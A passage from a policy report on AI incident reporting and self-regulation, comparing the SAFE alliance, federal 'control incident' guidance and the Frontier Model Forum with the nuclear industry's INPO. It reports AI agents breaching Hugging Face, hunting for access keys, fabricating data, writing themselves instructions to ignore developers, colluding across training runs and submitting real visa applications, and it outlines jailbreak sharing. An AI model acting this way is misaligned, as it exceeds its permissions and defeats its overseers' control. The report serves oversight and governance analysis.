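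The Hugging Face breach would clearly have met SAFE's test. If OpenAI had been a member and the deadlines had been counted from July 21, it would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by July 27 and publish a preliminary one by August 20. The outside investigators' report came out in late August, so OpenAI would have missed the second deadline only slightly. Most of the delay came before July 21, and the deadlines would have shortened it only if they had been counted from the irregular activity in May.

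In August, SAFE had more than 120 member organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. Its largest weakness was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has its own exchange.

### Control incidents and "super intelligence"

The October federal guidance deals with a problem that ordinary cybersecurity rules describe badly. In a cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a computer system or the information on it, whereas in a "control incident" the AI system itself causes the trouble. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it.

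"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker has tricked the agent into taking, for example by hiding commands in a web page it reads. A successful jailbreak would therefore not usually count. An agent that disabled its own monitoring would count even if it never touched anything outside the company. So would an agent that made an unauthorized payment, even though no hacking was involved. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

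A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example might be an agent's attempt to reach the internet that a firewall blocks. The definition is broad enough that a company running thousands of agents could record many such attempts in a day. Under the guidance, companies should therefore set criteria and severity scores in advance. The guidance lists a scoring system for incidents as future work.

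Its ten practices run from preparation to reporting. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Companies should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which would help a victim that notices an attack before the developer does.

American agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI, and NIST's AI center has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of May 2026 slides for a NIST workshop, still used the older term. By November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) used the new term for the same event. The term does not imply that an agent involved in an incident outperforms people at everything.

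The White House has gone further than the guidance. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced in October, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that delayed disclosure.

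### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, and how late

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). One model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. Another wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers. In a third incident, models in separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers.

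A law that requires reporting only after death or injury would cover few of these incidents. Several appear to meet the federal definition of a control incident, which came a month later. Knowing about them is still useful to other developers because similar agents may well behave in similar ways.

OpenAI also announced deadlines for disclosing its own incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. The company promises to disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will often involve third parties, will take longer and have no fixed deadline. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would fall into this group, although OpenAI may publish an early notice. An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior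 leadership.

In one incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, but about five months after the model submitted the first applications.

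Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay. Under a rule like California's, which gives a company 15 days from discovery, Anthropic might have been on time or nearly so, because the two months before anyone noticed would not have counted. A deadline that starts at discovery does little for a victim if the company rarely checks its logs, and it could give a careless company a reason not to check. Regulators could address this by also requiring companies to monitor their agents, or by starting the reporting period when a reasonable company would have noticed.

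These disclosures are also a poor guide to which companies have the most trouble with their agents. Meta has also disclosed unauthorized access by its models, but a company that publishes nothing may have had no incidents, missed them or kept quiet. Justin Philip Flores, the reader who commented on Accascina's article at CircleID, pointed to ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers first took its behavior for an ordinary security incident, then traced it to their own training run by matching firewall records. They mentioned it as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press did not notice for months.

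### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI responded to these gaps in a September brief, which proposed extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change matters more for California, where the law might not cover a breach if it began in a test.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks near misses will be the most valuable reports. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Krell says that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, but that other companies running similar agents need to know about it. Krell also thinks vulnerability disclosure is a poor fit for such cases, since there may be no patch to issue. The case for making these reports mandatory is weaker, because the Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary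 channels for most of them and a regulator can't easily check for an event that harmed no one.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The METR and Redwood investigation was valuable, but OpenAI chose its scope. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigation left open what the company knew and when. An investigator with a legal right to see records from May could have tried to find out.

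Two of the recommendations concern evidence. Developers should make it easier to tell whose agent did something, and the rules should specify which data developers must preserve. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. A victim that could identify an agent's owner would know whom to call. Preserved logs would also help investigators, but investigators would need copies that the agents could not alter.

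The brief's remaining proposals are to pilot safe harbors, which would give companies some protection when they report early and candidly, and to ensure follow-up on reports. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would reach the rest of the industry. The FAA lacked that kind of follow-up before the 2025 collision over Washington.

### The dispute over safe harbors

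A useful incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a vague report, or an investigation that avoids certain questions. SAFE's draft has no formal safe harbor. The alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been "very little pushback".

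The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic partly support that view, since neither company waited for a promise of immunity. But both companies made their disclosures after the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to the problem, and they chose what to include. Companies may be less forthcoming about an incident that injures someone.

The objection to a safe harbor is that it would excuse companies for harm to other people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that a foreign state that did what OpenAI's agents did would probably face an indictment or sanctions. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the breach. A broad safe harbor could have stopped such an investigation in return for information that Hugging Face had partly published already.

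The incentive to report depends on what the protection covers. A waiver of penalties alone, like the FAA's for pilots, would give a large AI company little reason to report under SB 53, because the law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost far more. Protection from lawsuits would be a much stronger incentive, but victims would lose their claims.

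A narrower option is to bar courts and regulators from using the report itself as evidence but still allow the same facts to be proved in other ways. Hugging Face could still sue using its own logs. This seems the better option for a pilot, especially if a company loses the protection when it reports late or hides part of what happened. It would help victims less when all the evidence is on the developer's servers.

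### Who would run SAFE

SAFE only partly resembles NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which the Linux Foundation and Nvidia both compare it. ASRS relies on pilots' voluntary written accounts and removes their names. SAFE would expect members to report incidents, preserve prompts and records of each agent's actions, and often publish an account within a month. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. Aviation uses recorder data outside ASRS, such as in airlines' flight-data monitoring and NTSB crash investigations.

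Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no organization in NASA's role. Companies and other participating organizations would run it, with government agencies present only as "non-controlling observers". The draft provides for independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. But members would still share an interest in how SAFE defines an incident, and some sell products that could be criticized or recommended in its findings.

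Accascina compares this with the management of internet names and addresses. The US government proposed handing it to a private body in 1998, but the arrangement didn't win broad international acceptance until 2016. Accascina wants international public bodies to help define incidents and distribute lessons from the start, but doesn't want governments to take SAFE over, since industry can build it faster. A company could correct errors and point out dangers in a draft lesson, but could not decide alone whether to publish it.

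Among American agencies, NIST comes closest to NASA's position because it writes standards and does not punish companies. The NSA, which co-wrote the federal practices, is an intelligence agency and might want to use what it learns about AI hacking. The Pentagon, whose official is designing the new reporting process, buys AI from some of the same companies. A foreign developer would have good reason to hesitate before reporting to either the NSA or the Pentagon.

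### Three dismissals at OpenAI

All of these schemes depend on employees willing to talk about what went wrong. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

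The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and OpenAI may have enforced such rules fairly. But an employee who works with outside evaluators every day may find it hard to know what the rules allow, and will probably say less after seeing colleagues lose their jobs.

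California's SB 53 might not protect a researcher who tells METR about a puzzling near miss. The law protects certain employees who take concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators. Under the text from the California Legislature, the concern must also involve a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The researcher may not believe that the near miss is either. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection.

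A safe harbor that protects companies from the state would not address this problem, because it would not protect the researcher from OpenAI. As a partial remedy, a developer and its evaluator could agree in writing on which employees may speak freely to the evaluator and about what, and have an outside person settle disputes before anyone is fired.

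## Peer inspection and sanctions: how the nuclear industry polices itself

OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. An American nuclear utility has much less say over who examines it. About every two years, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), some on loan from other utilities, visit each of the utility's plants. They grade the plant, and the heads of all the other utilities learn the grade.

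### Why the utilities founded INPO

Before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities paid little attention to how others ran their reactors. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history that draws on more than 100 interviews, reports that industry officials remembered each company as an "island unto itself". The accident, in which part of a reactor's core melted, damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Every utility now depended on how the worst one behaved, as the book's title suggests.

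The utilities founded INPO that December. James Ellis, who later ran it, credits one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory (Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). INPO now has 22 members. Their dues fund a budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives dominate the board, according to INPO's own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

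INPO therefore works for the companies it inspects. A few rules limit this conflict of interest. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, and visiting inspectors cannot inspect their own employer. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies often can't do.

### A plant inspection

The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), it described an INPO inspection team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings.

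Suppose the control room crews at a plant have stopped double-checking each other's work. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the plant's records look fine. As a standard part of the inspection, the team watches the crews handle a simulated emergency, and a visitor who supervises crews elsewhere notices the missing checks. The team then asks whether managers know about the habit and why they have allowed it. NRC inspectors look for violations of specific federal rules, whereas INPO compares the plant with the industry's own standards, which are often higher. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

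At an exit meeting, the team tells the utility's chief executive what it found. The team often adds impressions that it leaves out of the written report, such as a sense that managers dislike hearing bad news. The plant has to say how it will fix each problem, and INPO follows up. If a finding might help other plants, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the plant.

INPO changed this schedule in 2021. A full inspection by 18 to 25 people now alternates with a smaller visit, which may need only four people at a plant that performs well. Between visits, an INPO employee who follows about six plants studies their data and sends their managers a summary twice a quarter. The new schedule is less of a burden on good plants, but INPO now relies more on what plants report about themselves.

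### The grade

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and tells them every plant's grade. Around 2010, about 40% of plants got a 1, another 40% to 50% got a 2, and most of the rest got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner, which many more people attended, INPO named only the plants that had earned a 1. One former nuclear executive compared being named there to winning an Academy Award.

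Attendance at the meeting on grades is compulsory, according to Claims Journal, which interviewed several executives in 2010. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," said Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power. Morris always knew what was happening at the company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal units.

The grade therefore reaches the person who controls the plant's budget. It also reaches people whose opinions that person cares about and who know enough about reactors to recognize a poor excuse.

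### Acting on other plants' mistakes

INPO can require its members to act on a warning, whereas NASA can warn an airport about a confusing sign but cannot make the airport replace it.

Members have to report events at their plants to a shared database. They must file a first report on the most urgent events within six business days and a final report on routine ones within 90 days. INPO's staff look for events that could happen at other plants and write up some of them in reports, which are divided into four levels. Level 1 and 2 reports contain recommendations that every member must evaluate and act on, and inspectors check at the plant whether the changes worked. Level 3 and 4 reports describe events and trends but make no recommendations. In 2019, after visits to plants whose fuel rods had failed, INPO used a Level 2 report to set a new standard for keeping debris from damaging fuel.

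INPO is less strict about methods, and members can decide whether to use the good practices it recommends. Members have agreed to use what they learn to improve their own operations, not to gain a competitive advantage. INPO also sends its event reports to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, although American export controls have recently limited how much it can share abroad.

### From closer monitoring to a shutdown

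INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. It usually starts by watching a weak plant more closely and sending people to help. The worst plants go into a category called "Special Focus" and have to follow a recovery plan. If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive calls the utility's chief executive, then goes to its board of directors. The utility's leaders may also have to explain themselves to INPO's board, where the heads of other utilities sit. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

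Suspension would threaten the utility's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the industry owns, covers damage to plants and losses when they stop producing power. It sees INPO's evaluations and charges less to insure plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight. No utility had tried this by 2011, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss canceling the coverage of any that did.

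The NRC can go further and order a plant to shut down. When INPO finds something the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility first. If the utility has broken federal rules and does not report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known use of these powers was at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant in Pennsylvania. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the history in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

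In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that Peach Bottom was getting worse and many of its problems were old. They returned a year later and gave it a 5. Pate wrote to the company's chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 Pate met privately with the company's two top executives, partly because operators had made a mistake with the reactor's control rods. Other plants had already had similar incidents, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators to avoid them. In October the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the grade to a 4. The NRC was also complaining to the company.

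Late that year the company brought in six General Electric engineers to make the control room crews more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' behavior to managers and, when that failed, to the NRC. The agency confirmed information early in an investigation and then ordered both reactors to shut down on March 31, 1987 (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). Witnesses told the company about video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

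The oil spill commission gave INPO more credit for the shutdown than Pate did. According to the commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order, and a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. But Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after its first 5, and its grade was a 4 when the NRC closed it. INPO had noticed poor attitudes and weak supervision, but it apparently did not know that operators were sleeping, presumably because they stayed awake while inspectors were watching.

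INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO's next inspection resulted in another rating of 5. When INPO presented more findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why it was listing these problems when the company had just reorganized. INPO also had to argue with the company before it could read the interviews about sleeping operators.

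In his letter of January 11, 1988, Pate pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters had. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, to the utilities that owned shares of the plant, and to the NRC. Austin forwarded it on January 29 and wrote that the company believed it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March the Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations. Everett would retire as chairman and chief executive in April but stay on the board.

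INPO had warned the company for more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. INPO's criticism probably became harder to ignore once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactors. An NRC assessment found that even after the shutdown, the company did not at first admit how deep its problems went, and gave a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding" from the agency and outside organizations.

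### Has INPO made nuclear plants safer?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% by 2010. Ellis adds that a typical reactor went from seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' collective radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Changes other than INPO could explain some of these big improvements. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, utilities gained experience, some poor plants closed, and changes in electricity markets gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Because every utility joined INPO, researchers can't compare its members with similar plants outside it.

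Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can separate INPO's effects from those of the other changes only by making assumptions about how each one worked.

Safety and profit also tend to go together at a nuclear plant. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was a little under $1 million per reactor, so preventing one shutdown could pay for several years of dues. It is less clear how utilities would have responded to recommendations that made plants safer but cost money without saving any.

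Recent progress is unclear. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO wants to halve "consequential events", which can be precursors to more serious ones, by 2030. In its account in the NRC's report, INPO says this "is proving to be challenging". But Place said in a January 2026 interview that the industry had beaten its target every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but outsiders cannot see the plants' data to check.

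### Davis-Besse and the problem of secrecy

A plant can produce power reliably while a dangerous fault develops. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had probably been developing for years, but neither INPO's regular inspections nor the NRC had caught it.

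In 2003 INPO began special inspections for leaks of this kind. But people from the same industry may share the same ideas about which problems are urgent, so adding more of them to an inspection team does not always help. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting plants with too little rigor and skepticism. It has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

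The public can't easily judge this because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. INPO argues that utility employees speak frankly only if they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively. It also expects members to avoid using its documents in lawsuits. Frank interviews probably depend on some secrecy, but in 1986 people living near Peach Bottom had no official way to learn that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their worst grade. Pate marked the 1988 letter "private and confidential", but the NRC had received a copy and released it under the Freedom of Information Act.

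INPO's reputation could also weaken the regulator it depends on. The NRC already relies on INPO to oversee much of the industry's training. In 2026, with the White House pressing for more nuclear power, the NRC planned to reduce its own inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, according to Camacho. If the NRC became less willing to close a plant, utilities would have less reason to fear INPO's criticism.

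### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following year, Canada's chemical industry launched Responsible Care, whose members promise to keep improving their health, safety and environmental performance. The program later spread to dozens of countries, including the United States.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that American members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside it. The most likely reason is that a company could improve its reputation by joining without having to change much. Companies with poor records may also have had more reason to join, which would make the program look worse than it was.

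The American Chemistry Council can expel members that do not comply, but the oil spill commission cites research suggesting that pressure from other executives matters more than the formal penalty. INPO also relies on pressure from executives, but those executives have an inspection and a grade to discuss. If Responsible Care's members could not see how well each company was doing, they would have struggled to know which ones to press.

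### Why other industries have trouble copying it

Ellis thinks INPO had advantages most industries lack. One accident changed the whole industry. Utilities mostly served separate regions, so they had little to gain from a competitor's failure. They used nearly identical technology and had few secrets or patents to keep from one another. Ellis notes that people in medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had also looked at INPO's model.

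Despite these differences, the oil spill commission recommended that the oil industry set up a similar body. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal agency for offshore drilling, warned that inspections might reveal technical secrets. The commission did not want the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, to run the new body. It thought an organization with a record of opposing stricter safety rules would have no credibility as an inspector.

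New reactor companies may not all join the industry's system of self-policing. In April 2026 Camacho contacted the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors. Only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo, whose supporters include OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join as early as that year. Three others said they might join INPO's programs, and the remaining four did not reply or did not say whether they would join. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to adopt INPO's system without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

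Many reactor startups have only designs, while INPO mostly inspects plants that are already running, so it would be unfair to conclude that these companies don't care about safety. INPO has also attracted some newcomers, including TerraPower and X-energy, and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. But the startups resemble AI companies more than they resemble the utilities of 1979. They have investors to satisfy and, as Place told Gallier, a lot of intellectual property to consider, and most of them have never built a reactor.

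### Would it work for frontier AI?

A frontier developer would have a selfish reason to help a rival avoid a disaster that would hurt them both. Let L be what the developer would lose from the rival's disaster through new restrictions and lost public trust, and G what it would gain by taking the rival's customers. If the developer's help reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by d, that help is worth d × (L − G) a year to the developer, before subtracting the cost of helping.

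Suppose that an inspection program reduces the yearly chance of a disaster at a rival AI company from 2% to 1%, and that the disaster would cost a developer $10 billion. If the developer would also gain $4 billion from the rival's customers, the program is worth $60 million a year to it. If it would gain $12 billion, the program costs it $20 million a year. A utility in 1979 would have gained close to nothing because another company's customers could not easily switch to it, whereas AI customers often can switch. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, which may matter to a company's leaders regardless of its effect on profits.

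But L is not zero for AI. After the Hugging Face breach, the federal guidance and the proposed reporting rules covered developers in general, including those whose agents had not attacked anyone. A disaster that killed people would probably bring much stricter rules for all of them. Utilities started cooperating after an accident, however, and AI developers would ideally start before one.

Competition would also make the inspections hard to staff. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, or roughly 30 for each member. If only six companies train frontier models, every borrowed inspector would come from one of five direct rivals and might soon return there knowing a good deal about how the inspected company trains its models. The inspection body could give the most sensitive work to permanent staff and bar them from joining a developer for a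 year or two. It would then have to pay them very well, and it would lose some of what makes INPO useful, since visiting inspectors take good ideas home to their own plants.

The annual meeting might also be awkward, because a chief executive with a poor grade would have to explain it to five others competing for the same customers. Some of them might offer help, as utility executives do, but all of them would have a reason to leak the grade.

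The NRC's fine at Peach Bottom was $1.25 million, a record at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Keeping two reactors idle must have cost the owners far more. California can also fine AI developers, but no American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. An inspection body for AI could report a serious problem to officials who had no clear power to stop the company from training or using the model. The Frontier Model Forum does not inspect its members.

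An insurer could provide some of the pressure, but only if developers needed its cover as much as utilities need NEIL's. A very rich company might prefer to cover its own losses. The insurer would also have trouble setting prices without a long record of AI disasters. Large customers could instead refuse to buy from a developer that had failed an inspection, but they would have to give up a product they wanted, and they could not act on a grade that was kept confidential.

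Inspectors also need standards that the companies accept. INPO can compare plants because they do similar work with similar equipment, whereas AI developers disagree about which training methods make a model safe and often cannot prove that their own methods work. They may find it easier to agree on how to run their systems. Inspectors could check whether a company monitors its agents, keeps logs that the agents cannot alter, and can shut down a runaway agent quickly at any hour. They could also simulate an agent's escape and watch how the staff respond, as INPO does with simulated reactor emergencies. These checks would not require the company to reveal how it trains its models.

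## What frontier AI companies share with one another, and why rivals hold back

Six frontier developers have a private channel for exchanging warnings, though they do not inspect one another as nuclear utilities do. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the channel, has had a mandate to build one since it launched in July 2023. Its members signed the agreement behind the channel in March 2025, after the Forum spent about a year working out the scope with their experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

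### The March 2025 agreement

The six companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Sharing is voluntary, so each company decides what to send.

Before the agreement, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found. Neither company gave up much, since each had decided to publish anyway. The agreement also lets members share information they would not publish.

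Information-sharing among frontier AI companies covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern". Weaknesses include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. Threats are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, and a company might share threat indicators or details of who is behind an attack or how it works. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction.

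A company that shares a jailbreak reveals little about its business, but information about its models' capabilities is more sensitive. If a developer warns that its unreleased model can break into a well-defended network unaided, rivals learn how advanced the developer's work is and that such a capability is achievable.

The agreement has no category for safety methods or for incidents as such. The Hugging Face breach might have counted as evidence of a worrying capability, but a near miss caused by a badly configured test might not fit any category.

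The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information they receive, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief. One member might discover that a model will help with hacking if the user presents the request as a security exam question, and send the exact wording to the other five.

| Permitted use | What a recipient could do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the people who use it |
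| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its own model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what staff will do if the trick starts working on their model |
| Model evaluations | Add the prompt to an automated safety test |
| Safeguards | Adjust the filter that screens users' requests |
| Safety research | Study why the exam story persuades a model |
| Safety guidance development | Rewrite its internal policy on requests that claim to be educational |
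| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag accounts that try the same wording |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its other products for the same weakness |

Several of these uses can lead to new safety methods. For example, a company that trains its model on artificial variations of the jailbreak may find a better general way to teach models to refuse harmful requests. The published terms do not require it to share that method with the company that reported the jailbreak.

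Safety research is the most loosely described of the nine. The Forum's descriptions of the other eight all tie the use to safety or security in some way, often with the word "only" or "limited". The description of safety research just refers to promoting responsible development and enabling independent evaluations. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful, so a recipient could probably fit a good deal of commercially valuable work under that heading without feeling that it had broken a promise.

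### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that its members had exchanged material ranging from security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" to "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum did not explain what these protocols were, though they sound like safety methods.

It had also used the agreement to develop guidance on answering dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing models. A microbiologist and a would-be poisoner might ask a chatbot the same question, and companies have to decide how much the chatbot should say. A dataset that tests whether a model says too much or too little is a safety method. So rivals have already worked together on at least one kind of method, though this kind probably reveals little about how any company trains its models.

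In May the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the exchange with concrete improvements to safety and security across its members, but it did not name any of them. Neither update included the number of items exchanged, the number of members that had contributed, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. The Forum also has not described any penalty for misusing shared information or any check by an outsider.

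Some of this silence is reasonable, because a detailed example could reveal a jailbreak that still works somewhere. But NASA publishes the number of aviation reports it receives each month, and Google Project Zero publishes how many flaws software makers fixed on time. The Forum could publish how many items its members share each year, how many members sent at least one, and how long recipients usually took to fix a flaw. These figures would not help an attacker much. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether members share a few files a year or several a day.

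In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made from 2023 onward, including one to share information about risks with other companies and governments. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised.

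The average score across all the commitments was 53%. The Forum's six members took the top six places and each scored at least 60%, with OpenAI first at 83%. That is mildly encouraging, but the companies that joined may already have taken safety more seriously or had more staff to write about it. Membership could also have raised their scores directly, since two of the 30 questions were about a forum or mechanism for sharing information.

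The study's evidence ends in December 2024, before the Forum's members signed their agreement, so it cannot show whether the agreement works. It also measured only what companies had made public, so a company that privately warned its rivals about every jailbreak it found could have scored zero for sharing with them. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises, and the Forum's agreement seems to have the same weakness.

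### A severity scale and a plan for a second body

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. It rates them by how much capability they give an attacker, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rate software flaws. Presumably a prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get help with many kinds of attack would rate far above one that takes an expert a week and unlocks a single answer.

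A common severity scale would let members agree to send the worst jailbreaks immediately and the rest in a monthly batch. It would also make a published total more informative, since 10 severe jailbreaks matter more than 1,000 trivial ones.

The Forum wants to let more organizations into its exchange. In February it planned to start with a trial involving other frontier AI companies, and to build separate channels with governments and others where needed. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish, which would expand its sharing of methods. The May brief repeated most of these plans without naming a company or setting a date.

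Admitting governments to the Forum could make members more cautious about what they share, because officials could read about an embarrassing flaw and investigate it. The Forum could keep government officials in a separate group, as FS-ISAC does with regulators.

Three of the six members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a more ambitious body that would set safety standards without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, a power the Forum's exchange appears to lack. But FINRA also answers to a federal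 agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and without that supervision a similar body would depend on its members' willingness to punish themselves.

### The planned AI-ISAC

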